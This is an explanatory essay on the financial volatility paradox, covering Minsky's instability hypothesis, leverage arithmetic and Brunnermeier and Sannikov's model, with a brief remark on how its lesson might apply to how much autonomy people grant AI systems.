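# The volatility paradox: low measured risk before financial crises, and what it suggests about AI failures

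## What the volatility paradox claims

In financial economics, the volatility paradox is the claim that danger builds up in a financial system while measured risk is low. Calm markets make borrowing look safe, so banks and funds borrow more. Then a shock that they could have absorbed with less debt forces many of them to sell assets at once. Economists named the idea in the years after the 2008 crisis, but the American economist Hyman Minsky had argued long before that periods of stability lead to instability.

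The crisis followed the Great Moderation, the period from the mid-1980s to 2007 when output and inflation in rich countries fluctuated less than before. Measured risk was still low shortly before the crisis began. Brunnermeier and Sannikov cite this sequence as consistent with their theory in their 2014 article *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*. A risk measure that is low just before a banking crisis may be faulty, or it may measure something real other than the danger of a crisis.

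### The terms

Volatility is how much a price or another quantity moves around its average, usually measured as the standard deviation of returns over a period. A share that gains 1% and loses 1% in alternate months has a monthly volatility of 1%. Measured risk is risk estimated from recent observations, such as last year's volatility.

Banks more often quote value-at-risk, which Adrian and Brunnermeier (2011), in *CoVaR*, call the most common risk measure among financial institutions. It is the loss that a bank has only a small, stated probability of exceeding over a stated period. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level is $10 million, it should expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. Value-at-risk does not measure how much more the bank could lose. The estimate also depends on the data used. Adrian and Brunnermeier observe that risk seems tamed after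 a string of good news, and the estimate can jump when the next extreme loss arrives. This problem is worst when the data cover a short period.

Risk also differs by where it starts. Exogenous risk, also called fundamental risk, comes from shocks outside the financial system, such as a failed harvest or the closure of a large employer whose former workers stop paying their mortgages. Endogenous risk is the risk that participants create through their own reactions. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) illustrates it with the Millennium Bridge in London. A gust of wind makes the bridge sway slightly, the pedestrians adjust their stance, and their adjustments push the bridge further in the same direction, until they are all moving in step without meaning to. The swaying continues after the wind drops. In a market, bad news acts like the gust and sales act like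 the pedestrians' adjustments. Prices fall, some banks reach their risk limits and sell, and their selling lowers prices for everyone else. Forced selling that pushes prices down is called a fire sale.

A banking crisis is an episode of bank closures, forced mergers, takeovers or large state rescues. A steep fall in share prices does not count if no bank closes or needs rescuing. Researchers take the dates of crises from published chronologies. One example is the failure of American savings and loan associations in the late 1980s. Adrian and Brunnermeier pointed out on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2011), that no single one of these lenders threatened the system, but as a group they did.

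### The arithmetic of leverage

Equity is the owners' money in a bank or fund, equal to its assets minus its debt. Leverage is assets divided by equity. A bank with $100 million of assets and $90 million of debt has $10 million of equity and a leverage of 10, so a 10% fall in the price of its assets wipes out its equity. If the same bank had $95 million of debt, its leverage would be 20 and a 5% fall would wipe out its equity. In general, the fractional fall that wipes out equity is one divided by leverage.

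Smaller losses matter too, because a bank that wants to keep its leverage steady has to sell assets after each one. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what happens to both banks when asset prices fall 2%. It excludes any further fall that the sales cause.

| | Leverage 10 | Leverage 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets / debt / equity at the start | 100 / 90 / 10 | 100 / 95 / 5 |
| Fall in asset prices that wipes out equity | 10% | 5% |
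| Equity after a 2% fall | 8 | 3 |
| Leverage after a 2% fall | 12.25 | 32.7 |
| Sales needed to restore the starting leverage | 18 | 38 |

Every dollar lost forces nine dollars of asset sales at a leverage of 10, and nineteen at a leverage of 20. Higher leverage therefore enlarges the fire sale that follows a given shock, as well as thinning the owners' cushion.

Richard Bookstaber, a writer on financial risk who was then on the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explained in a blog post why low volatility might lead investors to take on more leverage. If volatility has dropped by a third, Bookstaber (2011) asked in *The Volatility Paradox*, why not take one and a half times the leverage? Bookstaber (2017) made the same point in *Our Low Risk (Low Volatility) World*, pairing half the volatility with twice the leverage.

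The reasoning has some merit. Ignoring interest, the volatility of a bank's equity is roughly its leverage times the volatility of its assets. A leverage of 10 on assets with a volatility of 1% gives 10%, and so does a leverage of 20 on assets with a volatility of 0.5%. In both cases, the assets must fall by ten standard deviations to wipe out the equity. So doubling the leverage is harmless if large falls have shrunk in the same proportion as everyday movements. If only the everyday movements have shrunk, the bank has halved its cushion against a crash that is as large as before. Danielsson and colleagues argue that this mismatch tends to arise in booms, because active trading by financial institutions reduces volatility while increasing the size of extreme events.

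### Three claims under one name

Writers use the name for at least three claims, which are easy to run together.

- **Calm tends to precede crises.** This is a claim about timing, and historical records can test it.
- **Calm causes risk-taking.** This is a claim about behaviour: banks, investors or regulators accept more risk because recent experience has been quiet.
- **Low exogenous risk does not remove crises.** This is a comparison between economies, or between versions of a model, that differ in the size of the shocks that reach them from outside.

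Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. If eight years in ten are calm and crises strike at random, about eight crises in ten will follow a calm year. To support the claim about timing, the evidence must show that crises are more frequent after calm years than after other years. Even that would not establish the claim about behaviour, because a common cause could produce the same pattern. Cheap credit, for instance, might steady markets and encourage borrowing at the same time. Volatility would then fall before crises without the calm itself leading anyone to borrow more.

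Conversely, an experiment showing that people take more risk after a quiet spell would not establish that crises follow, because the size of the response matters. Suppose asset volatility halves from 1% to 0.5%, and a bank raises its leverage from 10 to 12 in response. A fall of 8.3% in its assets now ruins the bank, where before it took a fall of 10%, but the volatility of its equity has dropped from 10% to 6%. Whether the bank is in more danger depends, again, on how the chance of a large fall has changed. Calm makes matters worse only if the extra borrowing outweighs whatever real safety the calm reflects.

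The claim about low exogenous risk does not depend on the other two. An economy with permanently small shocks could still have crises, and they could come at any point in its swings. The claim also does not assume that people become complacent, since the participants in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model anticipate shocks rationally. The claim is only that crises still occur in the calmer economy, though they may be rarer or shorter.

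The claim is hard to test against data because nobody observes exogenous risk directly. Brunnermeier and Sannikov write the volatility of an asset's value as a sum, σ + σ<sup>q</sup>, where σ is the exogenous part and σ<sup>q</sup> is the part that comes from changes in the asset's price as participants react. Market data show only the sum, so a year of low volatility does not necessarily mean that exogenous risk was low, and a study that counts calm years tests the claim only indirectly.

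### How the idea got its name

The abstract and introduction of an early draft of *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*, dated 31 May 2010 (Brunnermeier and Sannikov, 2010), describe an economy that is usually stable and occasionally falls into volatile episodes. They do not contain the name "volatility paradox" or the point about low exogenous risk. Both appear in the abstract of a later draft, dated 22 February 2011 (Brunnermeier and Sannikov, 2011). In it, Brunnermeier and Sannikov wrote that when exogenous risk is low, experts (their word for the bankers and entrepreneurs who manage assets best) take on higher leverage, "making the system more prone to systemic volatility spikes". The same sentence is also in the April 2012 draft (Brunnermeier and Sannikov, 2012).

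The published abstract is milder than the draft. In it, Brunnermeier and Sannikov (2014) write that endogenous risk "persists in crisis even for very low levels of exogenous risk". The draft's wording implied that lower exogenous risk makes things worse, whereas this implies only that it doesn't remove the problem. They also cut "and especially" from the draft's description of the system as prone to instability "even and especially" when aggregate risk is low. The article's introduction still has lower exogenous risk leading to more extreme volatility spikes in a crisis. But they also report that the peak level of endogenous risk hardly responds to exogenous risk in either direction, so the milder abstract describes their result more accurately.

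The term "volatility paradox" also developed through *CoVaR*, a paper that Tobias Adrian of the New York Fed and Brunnermeier first circulated in 2008. CoVaR is the value-at-risk of the whole financial system conditional on one institution being in distress. The abstract of the August 2009 revision, Adrian and Brunnermeier (2008), does not use the term. The February 2011 draft on the macroeconomic model cites a 2010 version of *CoVaR* for its measure of risk and its case for regulation, not for the term. By October 2011, Adrian and Brunnermeier were using "volatility paradox" to mean the build-up of systemic risk during credit booms, when measured risk is low, a meaning close to the claim about timing.

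In a September 2014 revision, Adrian and Brunnermeier credited Brunnermeier and Sannikov with coining the term. The 2016 version in the *American Economic Review* kept the credit but changed the definition to say that institutions take excessive risk when volatility is low. This is the claim about behaviour with the word "excessive" added, and it differs from the claim in the abstract of the credited article. All three meanings occur in papers that share an author.

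Later work has mostly kept the broad sense. *Tackling the volatility paradox*, which uses data on firms in 50 countries over more than 30 years, uses the name for fragility that builds up when volatility is low. Mendo (2020), in *Risky low-volatility environments and the stability paradox*, revives the stronger reading under a new name. In his model, more stable fundamentals make the economy more prone to panics.

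People outside academia sometimes credit the name to a different source. A press article, *Calm Financial Markets Give Regulators Jitters*, traces it to Bookstaber's post of 12 December 2011, almost ten months after the draft. The article also reports Richard Berner, director of the US Office of Financial Research, as saying that "anyone who has spent a week on a trading desk" could have described the effect. He added that academic and policy analysis was only starting to recognise it.

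### Bookstaber's objection

Bookstaber popularised the phrase, but after describing the paradox he denied that there was one. The usual lesson is to distrust current risk measures when they are very low. He thought this discarded useful information. In his view, the problem comes from treating volatility as something imposed on the market from outside, and unusually low volatility is informative when it is understood as a product of the market's own dynamics.

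He describes two channels that lower volatility before a crisis. When investors have borrowed heavily and are eager to buy, a seller can find a buyer after a very small change in price. And when investors dismiss bad news, it hardly moves prices. The resulting low volatility justifies more leverage, which lowers volatility further. In a crisis, both channels reverse. Investors no longer want to take on risk, so prices must fall a long way to attract a buyer, and every rumour prompts people to sell. Volatility then rises so far that it is again a poor guide to the risk ahead. He saw the same pattern in correlations between assets, which are low before a crisis, making diversification look effective, and rise sharply once the crisis arrives.

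If he is right, calm and crises are linked partly because leverage produces calm, and not only because calm encourages leverage. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that find low volatility before crises and conclude that the calm caused them. The model of Danielsson and colleagues gives his first channel some formal support. In it, well-capitalised financial institutions absorb shocks and keep volatility below the level that outside shocks alone would produce.

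Bookstaber concedes that low recent volatility usually does predict low volatility in the near future, since exuberant buyers tend to stay exuberant for a while, so low volatility doesn't show when a crisis will come. It can also mean simply that few shocks are arriving, and one has to look at balance sheets to tell whether that is the reason or whether many investors are crowded into the same trade. Adrian and Brunnermeier did so with a forward-looking version of their measure, built from each institution's size and leverage, the mismatch between its long-term assets and short-term debts, and market conditions. This version tends to be high when the ordinary measure is low. Its value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the differences between institutions in their contribution to systemic risk during the crisis. That is a forecast of where the stress would fall rather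 than when, but it suggests that some of the danger was visible while prices were calm.

The volatility paradox has been applied to AI because developers and users decide how much autonomy, access and scale to give a system based partly on its record so far. If that record shows only minor failures, they may give the system more than is safe. Evidence on the financial claims comes from Minsky's theory, mathematical models, simulations, experiments, the years before 2008 and two centuries of cross-country data. The AI analogy has to be tested against the record of AI incidents.

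## Minsky's argument that stability breeds instability

Minsky worked on his theory, the financial instability hypothesis, from the 1950s until his death in 1996. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992), a short paper, begins with a firm that borrows to buy expensive equipment. The firm promises to pay fixed amounts on fixed dates, but nobody knows in advance how much the equipment will earn. Minsky argued that an economy's stability depends on how comfortably borrowers' earnings cover the payments they have promised.

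### Hedge, speculative and Ponzi finance

Minsky divided borrowers into three groups. A hedge borrower (unrelated to hedge funds) earns enough to pay both interest and principal as they fall due. A speculative borrower earns enough to pay the interest but has to take out new loans to repay old ones. A Ponzi borrower doesn't earn enough to pay even the interest, so it borrows more or sells assets to pay it. The name recalls Charles Ponzi, who paid early investors with later investors' money, but a Ponzi borrower need not be a fraud. Wray and Tymoigne (2008), in *Macroeconomics Meets Hyman P. Minsky*, point out that some borrowers choose Ponzi finance because they expect to sell an asset at a higher price, while others fall into it when revenue falls short or interest costs rise.

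The table shows one firm in each of the three states. The firm earns 100 a year and has to repay a tenth of its debt each year.

| | Hedge | Speculative | Ponzi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt at the start of the year | 500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Interest rate | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Interest due | 25 | 75 | 120 |
| Principal due | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| Total due | 75 | 225 | 270 |
| New borrowing needed | 0 | 125 | 170 |
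| Debt at the end of the year | 450 | 1,475 | 1,520 |

The speculative firm and the Ponzi firm have the same earnings and debt, and differ only in the interest rate they pay. A firm with debt of 1,500 becomes a Ponzi borrower once the rate passes about 6.7%, or once its earnings fall below 75 with the rate still at 5%. With debt of 500, it would owe 90 in total at a rate of 8% and could still pay that in full. The example assumes that the interest rate on the whole debt moves with the market. If the loans had fixed rates, a rise would affect the firm only as each loan came up for renewal.

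A higher interest rate also lowers the value of the firm's assets. If buyers treat the earnings of 100 as permanent and value them at the market rate, the assets are worth 2,000 at 5% and 1,250 at 8%. If the firm has debt of 500, its equity falls from 1,500 to 750. If it has debt of 1,500, it goes from equity of 500 to a shortfall of 250, so it is insolvent as well as short of cash.

Minsky did not always apply his categories consistently. The 1992 paper lists banks as typical hedge units, but banks fund long loans with short-term debts that they must keep renewing, which makes them speculative by his definition. *The Minskyan System, Part I* (Tymoigne, 2006) records that he had called them speculative in the 1970s. The 1992 classification is probably a slip.

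Minsky drew two conclusions from the three categories, which he called theorems, though the paper contains no proofs. The first is that an economy is stable under some financing arrangements and unstable under others. If hedge borrowers dominate, it tends to settle down after a disturbance. The more speculative and Ponzi borrowers there are, the more likely it is to amplify the disturbance. The second is that long prosperity moves an economy from the stable arrangements to the unstable ones, which is a version of the claim that calm causes risk-taking. Together, the theorems imply that crises should tend to follow good times. Neither theorem compares economies with large and small exogenous risk, although Minsky added that booms and slumps can occur in his theory without outside shocks.

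### How prosperity weakens the system

After a severe recession, borrowers and lenders leave wide margins of safety. In Wray and Tymoigne's example, a buyer who expects an asset to yield returns worth $1 million today will pay no more than $750,000 for it, so that the returns can fall short by a quarter before the debt becomes a problem. Lenders protect themselves by charging more or setting stricter terms. If returns during the expansion then exceed everyone's projections, both sides conclude that their margins were wider than necessary and reduce them. The next buyer might pay $900,000 and borrow a larger share of the price.

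Competition also pushes banks toward riskier finance. Tymoigne quotes Wojnilower, who recalled advising commercial banks in the 1960s. His clients often asked how far they could safely breach the old standards of liquidity and capital, and he always told them to stay with the majority. Banks that went ahead of the others risked punishment by the Federal Reserve and those that lagged lost market share, but regulators could not punish everyone in the middle. Banks competing for business also encourage customers to replace long-term debt with short-term debt, which makes those customers more dependent on refinancing.

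A boom improves the record that lenders rely on. Minsky took his account of profits from the Polish economist Michał Kalecki. In a simple economy with no government or foreign trade, where workers spend all their wages and owners save all their profits, total profits equal investment. For example, if firms sell 800 of consumer goods to workers and 200 of machinery to one another, and pay 800 in wages, their profits are 200, the same amount they invested. If firms borrow to invest 250 the next year, their total profits rise to 250, and debts from earlier years become easier to pay. In Minsky's term, the profits validate the debts. A firm that expected to be a speculative borrower may even end the year as a hedge borrower, because it earned more than it had planned.

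So the good repayment record is partly a product of the lending. A lender sees few recent defaults partly because other lenders are still financing the spending from which borrowers earn their profits. Bookstaber similarly argues that leverage lowers volatility for a time.

Investment also depends on profits, because firms invest today only if they expect profits later, and those profits will depend on investment at that time. If expectations weaken, firms cut investment, which lowers total profits now, perhaps below what firms need to service debts from the boom. In Minsky's example of a trigger, the authorities tighten money to try to stop inflation. Interest costs rise, speculative borrowers become Ponzi borrowers, and existing Ponzi borrowers quickly lose their remaining equity. Borrowers short of cash have to sell assets, which is likely to lead to a fire sale.

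### Government deficits and rescues

Minsky thought that governments could contain this process, and that after 1945 they largely did. With a government in the economy, total profits equal investment plus the government's deficit. If investment falls from 200 to 150 while the deficit widens from zero to 50, profits stay at 200 and firms can keep paying their debts. *Minsky's Analysis of Financial Capitalism* (Papadimitriou and Wray, 1999) adds that deficits also support incomes and employment directly, and supply private investors with government bonds, which are safe assets to hold in a slump.

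The government has to be large for this to work. Papadimitriou and Wray put federal spending in the United States before the war at about 3% of national product, too little to offset a collapse in private spending. It later reached 20 to 25%. In the recession of the mid-1970s, unemployment rose to 8.9%, but disposable income did not fall in any quarter, mainly because transfer payments such as unemployment benefit grew quickly.

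Deficits may still not be enough if a very large bank or firm defaults and leaves its creditors unable to pay their own debts. Minsky's remedy for this was a lender of last resort, usually the central bank, which lends to troubled institutions or buys their doubtful assets.

Rescues prevent depressions, but they also spare people the losses from bad decisions. Lenders who expect another rescue have less reason to restore their margins of safety, so each successful rescue can lead to the next boom. Papadimitriou and Wray note that the United States had no financial crisis between World War II and 1966, and that crises then became more frequent and more severe, each one ending in an intervention. This sequence fits Minsky's account, but it is one country's history, and inflation and financial regulation were changing in the same decades. Minsky wanted governments to supervise balance sheets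 closely enough to limit the risks that rescues encourage, rather than stop rescuing banks.

Lenders may make identical loans whether they relax their standards after years of good repayments or because they expect a rescue. Better information about risk would help only in the first case, where the lender may be underestimating the danger. A lender who expects a rescue may already understand the danger and expect somebody else to bear the loss.

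### Cash flows rather than volatility

Stability in Minsky's argument means prolonged prosperity, in which borrowers earn enough to pay what they owe. It does not require quiet markets. Share prices may swing widely while firms easily repay their loans, and they may barely move in a depressed economy where nobody wants to borrow. A study that measures calm by the volatility of share prices therefore tests Minsky's theory only indirectly.

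Minsky preferred to judge an economy's fragility by where borrowers get the money to meet their payments. An economy is robust if most of that money comes from income, and fragile if much of it comes from new borrowing and asset sales. The total amount of debt can be misleading. Tymoigne cites Minsky's 1963 remark that American households had more debt relative to income in 1962 than in 1929, but were not necessarily more vulnerable. By 1962, households usually repaid mortgages in instalments, whereas a loan repayable in full at the end of its term leaves a household dependent on finding a new lender. If the hedge firm in the table had to repay its debt over two years instead of ten, it would owe 275 in the first year and become a speculative borrower without borrowing anything more.

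A critic in Advisor Perspectives' *What Would Minsky Do Now* (2016) objects to the emphasis on cash, arguing that the three categories have "no real content" because the line between interest and principal is economically arbitrary. Suppose, for example, that prices rise 5% in the year that the Ponzi firm's debt grows from 1,500 to 1,520. Measured in start-of-year prices, the debt has shrunk to about 1,448. The firm is paying down its debt in real terms, although Minsky's definition puts it in the most dangerous group.

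This is a good reason not to treat every Ponzi borrower as insolvent. The categories measure dependence on lenders better than they measure solvency. The firm still has to raise 170 of new money during the year, and if lenders refuse, it must sell assets or default, however much inflation has eroded the debt.

### Whether lenders must be irrational

Economists have also objected that the theory seems to require irrational behaviour. In *Non-Monetary Effects of the Financial Crisis* (1983), a study of why the Great Depression lasted so long, Bernanke wrote that Minsky and the historian Charles Kindleberger "have had to depart from the assumption of rational economic behavior". His own explanation was that bank failures and bankruptcies made it harder to tell good borrowers from bad, which did not require markedly irrational behaviour. He accepted in a note that irrationality might matter in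 economic life, but thought researchers should push the assumption of rationality as far as it would go. This is a preference about method and is not evidence that lenders behave rationally.

Tymoigne replies that Minsky's argument does not depend on euphoria, which comes late in a boom and is brief. Lenders can't know the future, so they rely on shared rules about what counts as a safe loan, though they may know these rules could be wrong. A run of successes then makes looser rules look justified. Yet Tymoigne also appeals to mental shortcuts and to people's tendency to discount the past. Minsky's sympathisers disagree about how much error his theory needs, and Pressman (2018), in *Hyman Minsky and behavioral finance*, traces the instability in it to human psychology and herd behaviour.

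It is rational for lenders to revise their beliefs somewhat after a good run, but a mistake to revise them too far. If a thousand borrowers repay during one boom, the boom helped all of them, so their repayments are not a thousand independent tests. A careful lender would learn something about the borrowers but very little about how they would fare in a slump. Minsky's argument that good times lead to excessive lending therefore requires lenders who overlook this, or who see it and lend anyway because they fear losing business or expect a rescue. Wojnilower's clients, who knew that they were breaching the old standards, fit the second description. Their behaviour was sensible for each bank but dangerous for all of them together. Experiments can test how far people overlook rare dangers after a quiet spell.

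### The paradox of debt

A harder objection comes from Minsky's own account of profits. Lavoie and Seccareccia (1999), in *Minsky's Financial Fragility Hypothesis*, argued that his analysis was faulty and that data from Canada and other rich countries gave it little support. Suppose one firm borrows 100 from a bank to buy a machine from another firm. Once the workers who built the machine have spent their wages, firms as a group hold 100 more in bank deposits. They owe 100 more but have also earned 100 more. Even if each firm tries to raise its leverage, the leverage of firms as a group need not rise, a result known as the paradox of debt. In a later version of their paper, Lavoie and Seccareccia wrote that Minsky had "subjected himself to the fallacy of composition", meaning he had assumed that what holds for one firm holds for firms as a group.

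Caverzasi (2013), in *The Missing Macro Link*, worked out when the extra profits fully offset the extra debt. In a simple economy where firms borrow for all their investment, the profits offset the debt if firms keep all their profits, or if households spend all the profits paid out to them. The gap between the interest firms pay on loans and earn on deposits must also be negligible. Firms' debt then stays at half their total assets, a leverage of 2.

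If households save part of the profits they receive, some of the money stays in their bank accounts instead of returning to firms. In Caverzasi's equations, if firms pay out half their profits and households save half of what they receive, firms that invest 100 retain profits of only 67. Their debt grows by 100 and their assets by 167, so their leverage climbs from 2 towards 2.5. Leaving interest aside, it levels off there, and rises further only if something else changes, such as firms increasing their payouts. Caverzasi shows that Minsky's assumption is logically possible, but does not claim that leverage must rise in a boom. He also accepts the empirical part of Lavoie and Seccareccia's critique.

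The total can also hide which firms are in debt. In the example of the machine, the buyer cannot use the seller's deposit to repay its loan. If the buyer earns less than expected, it may default even though firms as a group look no more indebted than before. *The problem of increasing fragility in the "financial instability hypothesis"* argues that leverage is only a narrow part of financial fragility. It adds that investment takes time to raise profits, so debt may grow faster than equity in the meantime. Ryoo (2013), in *The Paradox of Debt and Minsky's Financial Instability Hypothesis*, replied that the critics' models leave out margins of safety and the effect of asset prices on debt.

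These replies preserve the theory but change what counts as evidence for it. Minsky's defenders have to show that more borrowers come to depend on refinancing, since they cannot assume that firms' combined leverage rises in every boom. Showing this requires data on individual borrowers and on when their debts fall due.

### The missing timetable

Minsky's 1992 paper does not specify how long prosperity must last, or what share of speculative and Ponzi borrowers makes an economy unstable. That makes the theory hard to refute. If twenty good years pass without a crisis, a defender can say that fragility is still building, or that government deficits are containing it. Tymoigne lists similar complaints from critics who called the theory "vague" and from one who in 1967 described it as full of "empty boxes".

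A crisis after a short expansion need not count against the theory either. As the 2008 crisis spread, Wray and Tymoigne argued that banks that sell their loans have an incentive to overstate the quality of borrowers. Ponzi finance could then be common from the start of an expansion, and a long one "may no longer be necessary". This may well describe American mortgage lending in those years. But it removes the link between long prosperity and fragility, the part of Minsky's second theorem that historical data could most easily contradict.

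Researchers can test parts of the theory without predicting the date of a crisis. If it is right, lenders should accept thinner margins as an expansion lengthens, the share of borrowers who depend on refinancing should rise, and crises should be more frequent after long good periods than after short ones. Economists who model the argument mathematically have to specify how quickly borrowing responds to good times. Researchers can then use statistics to check whether crises follow, and after how many years.

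## A model in which low fundamental risk does not remove crises

Brunnermeier and Sannikov work out how much borrowers add to their debts when conditions improve, which Minsky did not specify. They start from assumptions about what borrowers want, what they know and how they can raise money. Exogenous risk is a single number in their model, so they can lower it step by step and calculate the effect on borrowing, prices and crises.

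### Experts, households and debt

The only asset in the model is capital, meaning machines, buildings and anything else that produces output. It can belong to experts, who represent banks and entrepreneurs combined, or to households, who use it less productively. In the main numerical example, a unit of capital produces 0.11 units of output a year when experts own it and 0.07 when households do. Unpredictable shocks raise or lower the productive power of all capital at once. The exogenous risk is the standard deviation of these shocks, which is 10% a year in the example.

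Experts in the model must keep all the equity in their businesses and can raise outside money only as debt, which households supply at a fixed 5%. Every gain or loss on the experts' capital therefore falls on the experts. If they could sell shares, they would hold all the capital permanently and households would carry the risk. Real investors often insist that managers keep a stake so that they have a reason to look after the business, and the ban on selling shares is an extreme version of that requirement.

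The experts' share of total wealth, which is their equity divided by the value of all capital, is then enough to describe the condition of the whole economy. If experts own 25% of the wealth and hold all the capital, they have borrowed the other 75% and their leverage is 4.

Experts earn more on capital than they pay in interest, so their share of wealth tends to grow. But they are less patient than households and would like to spend their profits. While they are poor, capital is cheap and each dollar they keep earns a high return, so they spend nothing. As they grow richer, they bid up the price of capital and the return falls, until they prefer to spend any further gains. Brunnermeier and Sannikov call this point the stochastic steady state. In their main example, experts then own 47% of the wealth and hold all the capital, so their leverage is 2.1.

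In the model, a crisis is a period when experts have lost so much that they have sold some of their capital to households. Output falls because households use the capital less productively, and investment falls because capital is cheap. Nobody defaults in the basic version, because prices move without sudden jumps and experts can always sell in time to repay their loans. The model's figures for time spent in crisis are therefore not comparable with historical counts of banking crises.

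### From a small shock to a fire sale

Suppose experts hold all the capital with a leverage of 4, so for every 100 of assets they have 75 of debt and 25 of equity. If a shock destroys 1% of the capital's productive power, the assets fall to 99 and the equity falls to 24, a loss of 4%. The experts' share of total wealth falls by about 3%, from 25% to 24.2%.

Poorer experts want to carry less risk, so they bid less for capital or sell some of it. Suppose the price of capital drops by 0.1% for each 1% fall in their share. The price then drops by 0.3%, which is a new loss on everything they hold. With a leverage of 4, this cuts their share by another 0.9%, and the price drops by a further 0.09%. Each round is 0.3 times as large as the one before. Brunnermeier and Sannikov call this ratio φ, and the rounds add up to 1/(1 − φ) times the original shock, which here is 1/0.7, or 1.43. The value of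 the experts' assets falls by 1.43% instead of 1%, and their equity by about 5.7% instead of 4%.

The ratio φ is the sensitivity of the price to the experts' share, multiplied by (leverage − 1). If the price were three times as sensitive, φ would be 0.9 and the loop would multiply the shock by ten. If φ were 1 or more, the rounds would never get smaller.

The multiplier depends on the experts' share of wealth. At the steady state it is exactly 1, because experts absorb a small loss by paying themselves less for a while rather than selling. It rises above 1 when their share falls below the steady-state level, and it is large around the level where they begin selling to households. A single modest shock therefore does little damage, but an unusually long run of bad shocks uses up the experts' spare wealth, and after that even small shocks move prices a lot. The economy passes quickly through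 this volatile middle range and spends most of its time either near the steady state or in a deep slump, where experts own almost nothing and take a long time to rebuild their wealth.

Experts don't mind risk as such, but they know that losses will come when capital is cheap and spare money is most useful. The more other experts have borrowed, the better the bargains in the next fire sale are likely to be, and the more reason each expert has to limit its own borrowing. This keeps leverage finite even when exogenous risk is tiny.

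### What happens as exogenous risk falls

The table gives Brunnermeier and Sannikov's solutions to the model for five levels of exogenous risk. Its last row is the sum of exogenous risk and peak endogenous risk. Times are in years, assuming the model's interest rate is annual.

| Exogenous risk | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak endogenous risk | 6.64% | 6.69% | 6.51% | 6.36% | 6.33% |
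| Peak amplification (endogenous ÷ exogenous risk) | 0.66 | 1.34 | 6.5 | 31.8 | 63.2 |
| Expected time from steady state to crisis region | 24.2 | 31.8 | 26.4 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| Time with some capital in households' hands | 14.16% | 6.8% | 3.35% | 3.12% | 3.14% |
| Time with over half in households' hands | 6.74% | 2.15% | 0.47% | 0.28% | 0.31% |
| Volatility of volatility near steady state | 9.58% | 13.75% | 35.33% | 127% | 239% |
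| Peak total volatility | 16.6% | 11.7% | 7.5% | 6.6% | 6.4% |

The main finding is that peak endogenous risk barely changes as exogenous risk falls a hundredfold from left to right. It levels off at a little over 6%, so small shocks can still produce large upheavals.

The rise in amplification from 0.66 to 63.2 adds little to that finding, because it comes from dividing a nearly constant number by one that shrinks. Total volatility at its worst falls from 16.6% to 6.4%, but the contrast with normal times grows. Volatility in a crisis reaches about 1.7 times its normal level in the riskiest economy and about 64 times in the safest. A bank that estimated risk from calm years alone would therefore underestimate crisis volatility by a far larger factor in the safest economy.

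As exogenous risk falls, crises first become rarer and then more frequent. Cutting risk from 10% to 5% halves the time that the economy spends with capital misallocated, and lengthens the expected wait for a crisis from 24 years to 32. At much lower levels of risk, the wait shortens to about three years, while the share of time spent in crisis levels off at just over 3%. Crises then start more often but take up no more time in total, so they must generally be shorter. They are also milder, since the share of time with more than half the capital misallocated falls from 6.74% to 0.31%.

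The table supports the claim that low exogenous risk does not remove crises, but gives only weak support to the stronger claim that it makes them worse. Peak endogenous risk rises by 0.05 percentage points between the first two columns. Brunnermeier and Sannikov also prove that at the very bottom of a slump, where experts have lost nearly everything, the volatility of the experts' wealth share is roughly 5% divided by the exogenous risk. This gives 50% when exogenous risk is 10% and 500% when it is 1%. By this measure the economy with lower exogenous risk is more volatile, but the measure covers only a group that owns almost nothing by that stage.

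Diversification would also look most reliable in the low-risk economy. In an extension with many assets, each asset has its own risk as well as the exogenous risk common to all. If both risks are 10%, the correlation between two assets is 0.50 at the steady state and reaches 0.73 at the peak of a crisis. If the exogenous risk is 1% and the asset-specific risk is still 10%, the correlation is 0.01 at the steady state, so the assets look unrelated, but it reaches 0.36 in a crisis. Bookstaber had described this rise in correlation in real markets. In the model, it happens because the same constrained experts hold all the assets and sell them together.

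The results do not depend entirely on experts being risk-neutral. In a second version of the model, experts and households are both risk-averse, and endogenous risk still spikes when experts start selling to households. The spike is again higher when exogenous risk is 5% than when it is 10%. But the risk-averse experts borrow less, and the economy is less likely to get stuck in a deep slump.

### Why the resale price matters more than the shocks

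Peak endogenous risk depends heavily on the price households would pay for capital and hardly at all on the size of the shocks. In the main example, capital would be worth 1.2 if experts could always hold all of it, and 0.8 if households had to hold it forever. Brunnermeier and Sannikov call the gap between these two values market illiquidity. When they reduce what households can produce from a unit of capital from 0.07 to 0.04 and then 0.01, the price households would pay falls and peak endogenous risk rises substantially.

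Neither of the two prices depends on exogenous risk, because each is the value of a stream of output to its owner. Smaller shocks therefore leave the possible fall in price as large as before, but they make capital less risky to hold in normal times, so experts keep less equity. They stop reducing it only when the danger of being caught in a fire sale is again large enough to deter them.

In this model, measures that raise prices in good times can make crises more severe. When Brunnermeier and Sannikov forced experts to retain their earnings until they were richer than they would choose to be, crises became less frequent but more severe. Better-funded experts had bid prices higher, so prices had further to fall.

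A guarantee against the worst outcomes addresses the problem more directly. If the government promises to top up the experts' wealth whenever their share falls to 0.2%, the price of capital can no longer fall to what households would pay. With exogenous risk of 0.1%, this promise greatly reduces endogenous risk at little cost to households. With exogenous risk of 1%, it raises the steady-state price only from 1.111 to 1.117. The promise has to be complete, because a partial rescue works like a reduction in exogenous risk, which has little effect on endogenous risk, as the table shows.

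Minsky worried that each rescue would encourage the next boom. In the model, that effect is small if the government pays experts in proportion to their remaining equity, because most of the money then goes to those who borrowed least. Real rescues have often gone to the weakest institutions, so this result can help in designing a rescue but doesn't show that past ones were harmless.

### Kocherlakota's critique

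Earlier models had a similar loop. In the best known, by Kiyotaki and Moore and by Bernanke, Gertler and Gilchrist, a shock reduces borrowers' wealth, which lowers asset prices and reduces their wealth again. Kocherlakota (2000), in *Creating Business Cycles Through Credit Constraints*, agreed that credit limits could turn small shocks into large and lasting swings in output. He also showed that the size of the effect was sensitive to the details of the economy, especially factor shares (how income is divided between inputs such as labour and capital).

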